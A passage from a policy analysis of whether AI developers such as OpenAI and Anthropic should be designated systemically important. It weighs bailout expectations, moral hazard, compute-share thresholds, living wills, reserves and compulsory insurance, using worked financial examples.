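Both companies are now much richer, and a $20 billion bill would hurt but not bankrupt them. They would become judgment-proof only if they caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far more than any known AI incident has caused.

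Even in 2025, Trout concluded that this was not the industry's main problem. Trout's gut feeling is that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident, because the race against other developers influences them more. That is an intuition, but it is a useful reason not to expect too much from any financial rule.

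### Fear of bankruptcy can raise or lower care

Owners who lose a company also lose its future profits, which the basic theory leaves out. If investors value the developer in the accident example at $1,000 billion, the risk of an accident that destroys it costs the owners an expected $10 billion a year, so the $5 billion precaution is worth buying.

Trout draws on a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which the effect of a company's fear of bankruptcy depends on what it expects to cause the bankruptcy. A company that mainly fears a huge bill for an accident will be careful, and may even spend more on safety than is worthwhile for society. But a company that mainly fears running out of money because of poor profits will take even less care than the basic theory predicts, because spending on safety makes running out more likely. Trout also cites studies that found that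 companies in financial difficulty had less safe products or more injuries at work.

Trout thinks AI start-ups mostly fear falling behind their competitors. They still have good reason to fix frequent, visible faults, because customers avoid a model that makes up facts or writes faulty code. But customers seldom notice work to prevent a rare catastrophe, so that work brings in little revenue.

A likely rescue would weaken both fears. If the state would keep a developer in business after an accident and let its owners keep their stakes, the owners would no longer expect to lose $10 billion a year and might stop paying for the precaution. But a developer that had neglected safety because it was short of money could afford to spend more on it once borrowing was cheap. The net effect could be more risk or less, and both outcomes occurred when Germany withdrew guarantees from its public banks.

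This possible benefit is more relevant to OpenAI, which has less financial room than Anthropic. But it is far from certain, because a developer with competitors close behind might well spend the extra money on computing power.

### Rescue that companies do not pay for

Governments usually don't charge companies in advance for the protection they get from a likely rescue. Economists call the resulting carelessness "charity hazard". For it to arise in AI, Trout argues, a disaster would have to be serious enough to force the government to respond, and the industry would have to seem too important to abandon. Trout thought in 2025 that the possible disasters met the first condition and that the industry was coming to meet the second, because administrations of both parties regarded AI as critical to the economy and national security.

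The government could help without bailing out a bankrupt company. It might pay to contain the damage, support the victims, or give the industry cheap loans and contracts. Such help appears to have been quite limited after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, although the companies responsible relied on the government's emergency services and funds.

A disaster might also turn the government against the industry. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American nuclear companies faced public anger and stricter regulation, and the industry's growth slowed. Trout points out that the more a developer expects this kind of backlash, the less it can count on a rescue.

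### OpenAI's "backstop"

On 5 November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested at a *Wall Street Journal* event that the government might guarantee loans for AI chips. OpenAI had by then committed to spending about $1.4 trillion on chips and data centres. Duffy, in *Why OpenAI went into crisis PR mode Thursday*, quotes her as saying that such a "backstop" "can really drop the cost of the financing". It would also let a company borrow more for each dollar its owners put in.

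In the example of the two projects, the owners find the risky project more attractive when loans are cheaper and when they have less of their own money in it.

When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for investment in chips, Friar said, "Exactly." She soon withdrew the remark on LinkedIn, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure commitments. The next day Altman wrote that the company did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres, and that it should fail if it made mistakes it could not fix. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout.

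Altman did support other kinds of help. He suggested that the government could build data centres for its own use and guarantee loans for new American chip factories. Two weeks later Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked the White House about any plans to support AI companies. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI* (2025) quotes her describing a familiar pattern: "take on enough debt, make enough risky bets, and then demand a taxpayer bailout". She also noted in her letter that OpenAI had been asking for wider tax incentives and loan guarantees for the industry. A guarantee for a chip factory could make OpenAI's chips cheaper, but it would not commit the government to saving the company.

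Sacks's promise did not bind anyone after him, and he had left the post by June 2026. Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* that President Trump was by then hinting that he liked the idea of government stakes in AI companies, which Sacks opposed.

### Why it pays to look too big to fail

Leicht doubts that OpenAI was trying to arrange an actual bailout, because it might never regain the trust of investors and the public after one. But he thinks the company benefits greatly if people merely believe that the government could not let it fail.

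This belief gives OpenAI political influence. AI developers need the government's help with building permits, electricity and access to data, and that help is becoming less popular. A president who fears that OpenAI's collapse would bring down the stock market will hesitate to withdraw that help. The belief also helps OpenAI raise money, because the prospect of a rescue reassures investors who worry about a bubble.

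Leicht traces the belief to three sources, none of which depends on designation. AI shares have driven up a stock market in which Trump takes political pride. OpenAI has made deals with many large companies and foreign governments, which might lobby for its survival. Governments also increasingly see AI as a strategic resource.

He thinks a real rescue is much less likely. The government saved American carmakers in 2008 and 2009 partly because they employed many people in Michigan, a politically important state, and it saved the aircraft maker Lockheed in 1971 because the armed forces needed it. OpenAI employs comparatively few people, mostly in California, where elections are less competitive. If it went bankrupt, voters might also doubt that AI was as valuable as the industry had claimed. And AI companies are unpopular, so a politician who rescued one could lose votes at the next election.

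If Leicht is right, lenders could overestimate the chance of a rescue, as some of Lehman's did in 2008. That belief would make loans to a developer cheaper, and the developer could use them to take more risk. The lenders would discover their mistake only when the developer failed. Taxpayers might pay nothing, but the damage would still spread to other companies.

Leicht also argues that the belief is most useful to OpenAI while it stays vague. Friar's remark weakened the belief because she said openly what others had only implied, and the White House then had to rule out a bailout. Designation would similarly force officials to explain what they would do if the company they named failed. A clear refusal to protect its investors could reduce expectations of a rescue.

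### Schiff's promise of no rescue

On 19 November 2026, Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, called on Congress to rule out a taxpayer-funded bailout of AI companies, writing that "No AI company is too big to fail" (Schiff, 2026). Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026) reports that he planned to introduce a Senate resolution after the Thanksgiving break. He is worried about the industry's growing use of debt and of separate companies set up to borrow for particular projects.

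Greg Casar and Maxine Waters, Democrats in the House of Representatives, had introduced a similar resolution on 29 October. It calls on the government to refuse emergency loans and new capital to insolvent AI companies and to help workers and retired people instead. It would express the House's opinion but would not have the force of law.

The idea also appeals to some conservatives. Townhall's *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (2026), an opinion article, argues that investors examine a company's value more closely, and executives make sounder decisions, when nobody expects a bailout. The example of the two projects supports this reasoning, because lenders who fully believed the promise would put the chance of rescue at zero, and the firm would then choose the safe project.

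They might not believe the promise, for the reason Bernanke gave about banks. Schiff himself says that AI poses a systemic risk to the economy, and governments have broken such promises when faced with systemic risk.

Congress would find the House resolution especially hard to honour. According to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*, it would also deny extra funds and exceptional regulatory support to financial institutions that were collapsing because of their exposure to AI. Congress would have to let a large bank fail during a panic if its losses had started in data centres. Few lenders would believe that the government would let JPMorgan Chase fail, even if they believed it would let OpenAI fail.

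### Does the label create the guarantee or put a price on it?

Critics of designation argue that lenders learn from it which companies the state considers too important to fail, which confirms a guarantee they had been unsure of. Defenders answer that lenders expect a rescue anyway, and that designation at least lets the state ask for something in return. The two sides disagree largely about how strongly lenders expect a rescue before any company is designated.

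Suppose lenders to the firm with two projects think there is a 10 percent chance of rescue. They ask for a repayment of 139.38 on the risky project, which leaves the owners an expected profit of 12.38, so the firm chooses the safe project. If the government then designates the firm, and lenders raise their estimate to 25 percent, they ask for only 130. The owners' expected profit on the risky project rises to 18, so designation alone leads the firm to switch to it, as the critics feared.

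But if lenders had believed in a 25 percent chance all along, the firm would already have been taking the risk, and they would have learned nothing new from the label. If designation then required the owners to put in more than 21 of their own money, the firm would move back to the safe project. The same rule would reverse the damage in the critics' case. The worst result comes when designation raises lenders' expectations without a rule to offset them.

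More than a decade after the 2008 crisis, lenders to the largest American banks still thought a rescue very likely, so they would learn little from a new designation. Lenders to AI companies seem less confident. Horowitz's opinion column *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* cites a Reuters report on CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips and has about $50 billion of debt. The cost of insuring $100 of that debt against default had risen to about $13 a year, and some of the company's bonds yielded almost 18 percent. Lenders who felt sure of a rescue would not have demanded so much. However, CoreWeave is a supplier, and lenders might be more confident that OpenAI would be rescued.

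Other events have probably strengthened expectations of government support. In November 2026 Trump pressed the board of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had resigned over a scandal. The company's value rose by almost $1 trillion in a day. Robert Reich, a former US labor secretary, said that Nvidia and Huang had "officially been deemed too big to fail", Common Dreams reported. The government had not lent Nvidia money or designated it, but investors saw that the president would intervene on its behalf.

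A government stake could send an even stronger signal. According to Townhall, Altman has offered the government 5 percent of OpenAI. With that stake, the government would lose money if the company failed, so lenders could reasonably conclude that it would try to prevent a failure.

The evidence suggests that many lenders to AI companies see a rescue as possible but far from certain. If so, the critics' argument is stronger for AI developers than for today's largest banks, because designation could still convince lenders that a rescue is likely. The defenders are right that refusing to designate anyone would not remove the expectation of support, since Nvidia's investors expected it without any official list.

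The defenders' case also depends on how companies pay for the government's backing. If the government charged the firm in the example a flat fee of 10 for a guaranteed rescue, the owners would expect 26 from the risky project and 5 from the safe one, so they would still choose the risky one. A fee of 28 on the risky project and nothing on the safe one would change their decision. Governments have often failed to charge according to risk. Trout notes that the American programmes that back terrorism insurance and nuclear power have charged essentially flat rates.

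The company may also pass the cost on to its customers. In *Systemically Important Technology*, Werbach and Zaring expected designated technology firms to recover the extra costs of regulation from their clients. The company can cover reports and inspections by raising prices, but this does not give its owners more to lose. Only a requirement that puts the owners' money at risk, or a charge that rises with the danger, would change the choice between the two projects.

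### If a developer runs out of money

Werbach and Zaring acknowledged that designation might signal that the government would rescue a firm, but they thought a technology firm was unlikely to benefit from this as a bank does, because no bailout would save it after a "tech disaster". This argument does not apply to ordinary insolvency, because the government can supply the money when a developer cannot pay for its data centres.

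The dispute between critics and defenders therefore applies fully here, and it matters more for OpenAI than for Anthropic. The wording of a designation would also matter. British law designates suppliers because of their services, and a government can keep a service running while shareholders and lenders take their losses. Lenders who expected this would have little reason to charge lower interest. But they would treat designation as a guarantee if they thought the government would have to pay all the company's bills to save the service.

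### If the service stops

Werbach and Zaring's point is strongest when a technical fault or a cyberattack interrupts a service. A Treasury loan cannot repair faulty software, and customers may leave before it is fixed. Developers therefore have reasons to avoid such failures, and expecting a bailout would hardly weaken them. A developer may still spend too little on backup systems because it does not bear all the losses of the businesses that depend on it, but it would do so whether or not it was designated.

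An interruption over an unpaid bill is different because public money could restore the service almost at once. If a cloud company switched off a developer's computers for nonpayment, thousands of customers would be demanding within hours that the government act. Suppliers who expected the government to pay could safely let the developer run up larger debts, much as lenders to a protected bank do.

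### If the models cause the harm

Moral hazard depends on what happens to a developer's owners, and a government can protect them even though, as Werbach and Zaring rightly say, money could not undo a disaster caused by an AI model.

Designation could make AI developers take more risk by limiting how much they have to pay their victims. In their opinion article *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer call this kind of help a "covert" bailout, along with looser regulation and tax relief. They report that on 12 November 2026 the White House urged federal agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents, and they argue that this protects AI developers from claims after major hacks. The White House presented the change as an update of old rules. The policy did not require anyone to designate a developer.

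A cap on liability could affect how careful a developer is much more than designation alone would. The developer worth $1,000 billion had a 1 percent chance each year of an accident that would destroy it, so its owners expected to lose $10 billion a year and were willing to spend $5 billion on prevention. If the law capped their liability at $20 billion and the company survived, they would expect to lose only $0.2 billion a year, and spending $5 billion on prevention would no longer be worth it to them.

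The defenders' argument is also weak here. A charge based on what lenders might lose would cover only a small part of $3 trillion in damage, because most of the victims would not have lent money to the developer.

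## Would designation reward size and deepen dependence?

Designation would favour the largest AI developers if it made their borrowing cheaper and cost every designated company about the same. A charge that rose steeply enough with size would reverse that advantage. Duties that apply only to the leading developers would do little harm to start-ups, but growing past the threshold could cost a mid-sized developer money.

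How customers would react to designation is still unknown. British and EU authorities began designating technology suppliers so recently that nobody appears to have published evidence of banks moving towards or away from those suppliers.

### A fixed cost and a cheaper loan

Suppose designation costs any developer $200 million a year in staff, audits and reports, and that lenders, now more confident of a rescue, charge it half a percentage point less interest. A developer with $60 billion of debt saves $300 million a year in interest, for a net gain of $100 million. One with $10 billion of debt saves $50 million, for a net loss of $150 million. A developer breaks even at $40 billion of debt, because half a percent of that is $200 million.

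By the same arithmetic, designation rewards mergers. Two developers with $25 billion of debt each would lose $75 million a year if the government designated them separately. If they merged, the new company would owe $50 billion and gain $50 million a year from designation. American banks had a similar motive when they overpaid for mergers that took them past $100 billion in assets.

A government could add a yearly charge that rises with size. The last two columns below show two versions, both of which exempt the first $10 billion of debt and charge a percentage of the rest.

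| Debt | Interest saved | Net gain or loss without a charge | With a 0.3 percent charge | With a 0.7 percent charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $50 million | −$150 million | −$150 million | −$150 million |
| $40 billion | $200 million | 0 | −$90 million | −$210 million |
| $60 billion | $300 million | +$100 million | −$50 million | −$250 million |

The 0.3 percent charge cancels the largest developer's gain, but that developer still does better than the smallest because each extra $1 billion of debt saves $5 million in interest and adds only $3 million to the charge. At 0.7 percent, the extra charge is $7 million, so growing leaves a developer worse off. Designation can therefore still reward size when the charge increases with size, if the charge rises more slowly than the benefit.

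Anthropic has little ordinary debt, but designation could lower the prices its suppliers charge. It owes them $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027. If they saw less risk in supplying it and cut their prices by 0.3 percent, Anthropic would save about $212 million, enough to cover the cost of designation.

The saving is the doubtful part of the example. If lenders learned nothing new from designation, every designated developer would be $200 million a year worse off.

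### Behaviour around a threshold

Designation gives developers a reason to stay below the threshold if it would hurt them, or to grow past it if it would help them. Banks shrink their balance sheets for a few days in December to lower their systemic-importance scores, and GE Capital sold most of its business to escape designation.

The EU's Digital Markets Act puts extra duties on very large platform companies, which it calls gatekeepers. A service is normally covered if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Apple argued that Safari was three different browsers, for iPhones, iPads and Macs, and that only the iPhone version was big enough. The European Commission treated them as one browser. The Act also forbids companies to split a service to get under the thresholds.

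Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, applies its strictest rules to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. In February 2024 the messaging service Telegram reported 41 million. Later that year the *Financial Times* reported that EU officials were checking whether Telegram had undercounted.

Thresholds based on the computing used to train a model have the same weakness because, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, governments rely on figures that developers report themselves. A developer could also stop training just below the threshold, but the EU's AI Act limits the benefit of doing so because the Commission can designate models below it. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) explains how the Commission could designate ESM3, a biology model trained with about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold.

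Britain's test for critical third parties has no numerical threshold, but the law firm Morrison Foerster expects the availability of substitutes to influence future decisions (*UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*). A developer could therefore stay off the list by helping its customers keep alternatives, which is what regulators want. But a developer that wanted to be on the list would have to make banks more dependent on it.

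Some AI companies might want to be designated. In Britain a company cannot apply for the status, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *UK Approach to Critical Third-Party Supplier Designation Published*. The EU's rules for suppliers to financial firms allow companies to volunteer, and the official who directs oversight there says AI companies have shown interest.

### What a 5 percent test would invite

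Greg Jensen proposes regulating any company with more than, for example, 5 percent of American or global computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total at about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, counting all chips sold. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

The shares below use that total. The usage estimates come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The figure for Google's holding comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and an article reposted on longform.social gives Epoch's figures for Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle.

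| Company | Share of world computing power it owns | Share its AI developers use |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About 25% | About 8% |
| Microsoft | About 17% | No estimate |
| Amazon | About 13% | No estimate |
| Meta | About 11% | About 5% |
| Oracle | Just over 5% | No estimate |
| OpenAI | Very little | About 9% |
| Anthropic | Very little | About 6% |
| SpaceXAI | About 3% | About 3% |

An ownership test would mainly encourage companies to rent chips rather than buy them. OpenAI and Anthropic already rent nearly all their computing power for ordinary business reasons, but both are reportedly interested in buying their own, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The test would give them a reason to keep renting and would favor deals like Anthropic's $63 billion lease, in which a new company owns the chips.

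A company could split up its computing power nearly as easily. Some of the chips that Epoch AI attributes to technology companies belong partly to outside investors, through joint ventures or companies set up for one project. Meta's planned Hyperion data centre will have this kind of ownership. A company with 8 percent of the world's computing power could put half of it into such a venture and report 4 percent, unless regulators counted affiliates together.

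Oracle is the clearest candidate for staying just below the designation threshold, since postponing a few deliveries might be enough. But it had more than $100 billion in debt at the end of 2025. Under the assumptions of the borrowing example, designation would earn it at least $300 million a year, so it might prefer to stay above the threshold.

Under a test of use, developers could not avoid designation by renting computers, but they could still hand work to their cloud partners. Microsoft, for example, runs OpenAI's models on its own computers and sells access to them. Epoch AI estimates that including this work might raise OpenAI's total by around 25 percent. A developer with 6 percent of world use could pass a fifth of its work to a cloud partner and fall to 4.8 percent, even though its models served as many people as before.

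Measurement would cause disputes too. Epoch AI's range for Anthropic runs from 842,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 4 to 9 percent of the total. Many chips sold by the end of 2025 were not yet running. If only 12 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's lowest estimate, were in operation, SpaceXAI would also cross the threshold. Regulators would need the companies' records and a fixed rule for which chips count.

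The test is unlikely to make anyone buy chips just to be designated. The leading developers already want all the computing power they can get, and 杨 reports that Jensen would consider capping how much one company may hold. More worryingly, the test would count idle chips as much as busy ones, which would discourage the biggest owners from keeping the spare capacity that a failed developer's customers would need.

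### Rivals

Fixed costs are a heavier burden for small companies. A cost of $200 million is about 0.3 percent of Anthropic's latest annualized revenue, but 40 percent for a developer with $500 million in revenue. RedState's *Are AI Companies Warning Us About AI, or Negotiating With Government?* (2026), an opinion article, describes the suspicion that the leading developers are asking for safety rules because they can afford "armies of lawyers, engineers, and compliance officers" and a start-up cannot.

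The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, gives that suspicion some support, because it applied to companies of every size. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, studied the outside suppliers that websites use for advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. In the week after enforcement began in May 2018, websites used 15 percent fewer of these suppliers for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17 percent. Both changes had faded by the end of 2018.

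Supporters of designation reply that it would spare small developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that only a few companies can train the most advanced models, and only once or twice a year, so a high computing threshold would exempt everyone else. American bills often use such thresholds, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would require independent safety tests only for models above a computing threshold, which fits poorly with the theory that the company wants to burden start-ups with regulation.

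The Digital Markets Act also confines its duties to very large companies, and by May 2024 the Commission had named only seven. Some small rivals have benefited. After the Act forced Apple and Google to let phone users choose a browser, Aloha, a small browser company in Cyprus, told Reuters that its EU users had risen by 250 percent in March 2024. But Aloha gained because the Act's duties are meant to open markets. Rules on capital, testing or emergency plans would not bring an entrant new customers, so it would benefit at most from being exempt.

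Designation is a bigger concern for companies in the middle. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, objected to its gatekeeper status, arguing that it was a challenger and that the label would protect older rivals. An EU court rejected its case in July 2024. In the borrowing example, a challenger with $10 billion of debt that crossed the threshold would start losing $150 million a year, while the leader with $60 billion gained $100 million. The challenger might decide to stay small or sell itself to the leader.

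An exemption also does nothing about the leader's cheaper loans. If a challenger had to borrow $100 billion to catch up, an interest rate half a percentage point higher than the leader's would cost it an extra $500 million a year, even if it had no compliance costs. For companies competing at the top, this is probably a bigger problem than compliance. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, and $200 million in compliance costs would be only 0.4 percent of that.

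Customers may pass some of the burden to companies the law exempts. In *EU regulators designate critical ICT third party providers under DORA*, the law firm TLT expects British financial firms to start demanding EU-style resilience standards from their technology suppliers even where no law requires them. A start-up that wants to sell to banks might therefore have to meet much the same standards as a designated company. In a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that rules aimed at the users of AI can hurt developers by discouraging customers from adopting it.

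### Customers

A bank's purchasing manager may find the choice of a designated supplier easier to defend. If the service fails, colleagues are less likely to blame someone who chose a company that the Bank of England oversees. The choice can also be sensible, because a designated supplier must test its resilience and report incidents, while a competitor may do neither.

The British government has said that designation is not a judgement of quality. The FCA's *CTPS 14.1 Referring to oversight by the regulators or Treasury designation* forbids designated companies from implying that the status gives them any advantage. But buyers can read the official list, and Compare the Cloud expects purchasing and compliance teams to face questions about the regime within the year.

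The label could also reduce dependence, by showing a bank's directors how many other firms rely on the same supplier. Shelby advises firms to connect their software to AI models through a common interface, so they can switch models, and to avoid features that only one developer offers. A firm should also add up everything it gets from one developer, including models inside software bought from other companies, because losing every use at once could be critical even if losing any one would not be.

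This is advice, so it doesn't show how many firms follow it. Following it costs money and may not reduce the danger to the system much. A bank that moves half its work from Amazon to Microsoft depends less on Amazon, but banks as a group still rely on the same few companies.

The British and EU regimes do not yet provide clear evidence either way. The first British designations are less than five months old and the EU's first list is about a year old, while large technology contracts often run for several years. The biggest cloud companies are all on both lists, so there is no similar undesignated company to compare them with. Banks also have other reasons to diversify, such as the cloud outage that hit many financial firms in October 2025.

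Better data should arrive soon. From 18 March 2027, British financial firms covered by new reporting rules must send regulators a register of their important suppliers every year, Morrison Foerster reports. These registers will come too late to show which suppliers banks used before the 2026 designations. But if the Treasury designated an AI developer after March 2027, regulators could compare banks' choices before and after the designation. EU authorities already have registers from before their first list of designated suppliers and could make that comparison now.

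Until somebody does, designation seems more likely to nudge customers towards designated suppliers. Choosing a company from the official list costs a bank nothing, whereas a second supplier that can take over is expensive. Websites responded similarly to the GDPR by keeping their largest suppliers and dropping smaller ones, even though they had no official list to choose from.

### Becoming hard to abandon

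In the 1770s the British government propped up the failing East India Company with subsidies and protective laws because the company's collapse would have damaged the empire as well as its shareholders. Leicht thinks OpenAI is seeking similar protection through deals that give its partners a reason to lobby for its survival. Chip suppliers expect years of payments, established American companies have agreed to adopt its products, and foreign governments are counting on it for software and data centres.

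A developer would want most of these contracts anyway, because large customers pay well and data centres take years to build. The contracts don't prove that the developer is trying to become too important to fail. But an expected rescue can make a loss-making contract worth signing.

Suppose a developer's contract with a government department makes lenders slightly more confident of a rescue, so they cut its interest rate by 0.05 percentage points. With $60 billion of debt, the developer saves $30 million a year. It could sell to the department at a loss of just under $30 million a year and still make money overall. A rival with $10 billion of debt would save only $5 million from the same rate cut, so it could not afford to match the discount. The department would pay less, but might not notice that it had also made the larger developer harder to replace.

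Designation could strengthen this motive. Britain's test is based on reliance, so contracts that make it harder for financial firms to leave a developer also make that developer more likely to qualify. A developer that expected to benefit from designation would have another reason to seek such contracts, while one that expected to be worse off might have reason to avoid the most critical work.

Some governments may want to depend on a developer. An interview published by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, discusses a bargain for middle-sized countries that have no leading developer. Such a country would build data centres for an American developer, and in return the developer would guarantee it access to the best models on terms at least as good as American customers get. The country would gain some protection against losing access. But if the developer failed, the country could lose both that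 access and the data centres' main tenant, so it would have a strong interest in a rescue.

Government contracts do not always protect a developer. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. By mid-2026 it had blacklisted the company as a supply chain risk, and Anthropic was fighting the decision in court, according to TNW's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The blacklisting did not cripple Anthropic, because thousands of businesses were still buying its models.

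## Which requirements would offset these incentives, and do they need designation?

The most useful requirements would make an AI developer's failure less damaging. They include emergency drills, a funded plan to keep the models running after insolvency, and backups for customers. They would also make a government's promise not to rescue the developer easier to believe, because the government has less reason to break it when a failure would do little harm. Requiring more shareholder money would discourage financial risk-taking, but would do much less to prevent harm from the models.

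Few of these requirements strictly need designation. A law could apply them to every developer above a threshold, or to developers' customers and lenders. A living will comes closest to needing designation, because officials have to decide which of a particular company's services must continue.

| Requirement | Failure it mainly addresses | Main weakness | Must officials name the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
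| Emergency drills | Interruption of service | Developers prepare for the test they expect | No |
| Living will | Insolvency, and the interruption that could follow | It may not work if the whole industry is in trouble | Probably, in practice |
| Reserves and shareholder funding | Insolvency | Money cannot repair a faulty model | No |
| Compulsory insurance | Harm from models | Insurers can cover only a small part of a catastrophe | No |
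| Backup duties for customers | Interruption of service | Backups may lack capacity or share a supplier | No |

### Emergency drills

In *Systemically Important Technology*, Werbach and Zaring adapt the bank stress test into an emergency drill that designated technology firms would carry out once or twice a year. Each firm would have to show how its systems would cope with an unlikely but severe event.

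Suppose a developer rents half its computing power from one cloud company, 30 percent from a second and 20 percent from a third. It uses 40 percent of the total to serve customers and the rest for research. If the largest supplier failed, the other two could provide enough computing power for every customer, as long as the developer paused most of its research. A drill would show whether its models run on the other suppliers' chips and how long the move takes. Anthropic uses most of its computing power for research, so it may have more to redirect in an emergency than the shortage of chips suggests.

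Drills could also cover the other kinds of failure. In a financial drill, the developer would assume that its revenue halves and investors refuse to put in more money. In a safety drill, it would practise withdrawing a dangerous model and moving customers to an older version within hours. The safety drill would ease the conflict between stopping a harmful model and keeping a service running.

A developer can prepare for the drill scenarios it expects and neglect others, as banks can. It is also unclear who would run the drills. Werbach and Zaring thought the job needed programmers, computer scientists and economists as well as lawyers, and knew of no American agency with that mix of staff. A law could require drills of every developer above a certain revenue, so designation isn't necessary for this requirement.

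### A living will for an AI developer

Suppose Calder, an invented developer, has revenue of $40 billion a year and has promised to pay cloud companies $70 billion a year for computing, of which $20 billion is for serving customers and $50 billion is for research. Staff and other costs of running the service come to another $4 billion. Investors then refuse to provide more money, and Calder cannot pay its bills.

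A bankrupt AI developer would still need staff to run its models. In Chapter 11, the American procedure for reorganising a bankrupt company, the existing managers usually stay in charge under court supervision while they renegotiate its debts. *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, a plan for the next crash by the think tank New Consensus, would instead hand the company to a public receiver, who would put continuous service ahead of repaying creditors. Either way, the service would depend on engineers whose shares had become worthless and whom rivals were trying to hire. Calder's living will would therefore have to identify the essential staff and set aside money to keep them.

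The computing may be easier to pay for than Calder's debts suggest. The service brings in $40 billion a year and costs $24 billion, excluding research. If half the customers left and the computing they used was no longer needed, it would bring in $20 billion and cost $14 billion. The cloud companies would lose their research orders but still earn money by supplying the service.

A developer's living will should include its suppliers' agreement to keep serving it in bankruptcy as long as somebody pays the new bills. American bankruptcy law already generally prevents a supplier from cancelling a contract just because the customer has gone bankrupt. But a supplier that can leave for any reason on 90 days' notice, as SpaceX could under an early contract with Anthropic, might be harder to keep.

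Calder would also need cash on the first day, because many customers pay weeks after they use the service. Two months of costs come to $4 billion. Calder could put that money in a trust in advance, so that its other creditors couldn't take it.

A developer with many free users would have weaker finances, and might lose money even without research spending. Its plan would have to set the order in which its services end, perhaps with free chat first and payment screening last. Without research, any developer's models would soon fall behind its rivals'. The plan would give customers time to leave but probably wouldn't save the company.

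Customers would need notice, perhaps six months, and copies of their data, instructions and custom settings in a form that other developers could use. A bank would have to test the new model before using it for payments, because two models can answer the same request differently. Rivals might lack the chips to serve all of Calder's customers at once, but Calder's research chips would be idle. If the cloud companies had agreed in advance to rent these chips to whichever developers took on Calder's customers, those customers could move much faster.

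A single buyer could take over the whole service, which would be simpler for customers. But few companies could afford it, and most of them already dominate cloud computing. Regulators had the same difficulty with the Bank of the Commonwealth in 1972, when the obvious local buyers were already too large.

The living will must also protect the model weights, the numbers a model has learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model. New Consensus warns that a hostile government could buy the weights cheaply in an ordinary liquidation, and proposes requiring a national security review of any sale. But a thief could copy them before any sale, especially if Calder had stopped paying its security staff. Their wages would therefore have to be among the first bills paid.

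New Consensus would also require developers to leave copies of their code with an independent custodian. Doing the same with the weights would guard against loss, but every extra copy gives thieves another target. Calder could instead keep the weights where they are and give the custodian the keys to unlock them.

Under the same plan, officials could forbid a failing developer to delete its models, even if the developer's own rules required deletion. That makes sense if the company has simply run out of money. If it failed because its model caused a disaster, deleting the model might be right, so the living will should specify who can decide to do so.

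The greatest weakness of a plan like Calder's is that it relies on healthy rivals and suppliers, which might not have the money to take on the developer's customers in a crash that hit the whole industry. Officials might also abandon the plan, as the Swiss did with Credit Suisse. And they would need a way to make developers take planning seriously. If a bank repeatedly files a poor plan, American regulators can demand more capital, restrict its growth or make it sell businesses, but no regulator has such powers over AI developers.

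A law could require living wills from all developers above a threshold. But officials would still have to read each plan, decide which services were essential and negotiate changes, which is very close to designation.

### Reserves and shareholders' money

As a substitute for bank capital, Werbach and Zaring suggest a "rainy day" fund that a firm could use to hire security experts after a cyberattack or programmers after a disastrous software fault. They concede that capital requirements have no clear equivalent in technology, and leading developers can already afford this kind of emergency help.

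Requiring each developer to hold enough money to cover its next 12 months of computing commitments would have more effect. Anthropic would pass easily, because its reserves are about three times what it owes in the year to September 2027. OpenAI's commitments average almost $190 billion a year, well above the money it has available. Unless its payments start below that average, it would have to raise more money or promise to spend less.

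The effect of a reserve requirement depends on where the money comes from. A developer that borrowed to fill its reserve would be better able to pay its bills for a while, but its owners would have no more to lose. If shareholders supplied the money, they would have more to lose, which would also discourage the risk-taking that an expected rescue encourages. The drawback is slower investment, especially by challengers that struggle to raise money. The requirement could apply to any developer with more than, say, $10 billion of computing commitments, so nobody would have to decide which developers are systemically important.

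A reserve for accident victims gives a developer's owners a new reason to prevent a catastrophe only if they have to add money to the company. If a developer with $200 billion of assets just moves $20 billion of them into a compensation fund, victims may get paid sooner, but the owners still lose the same $200 billion in a catastrophe.

### Compulsory insurance

Unlike a reserve, an insurer would be an outsider that loses money when the developer is careless, and it could inspect the developer, raise the premium or refuse cover. Trout proposes compulsory insurance only for catastrophes. Existing policies probably cover most of the smaller losses that AI has caused so far, but they usually exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure.

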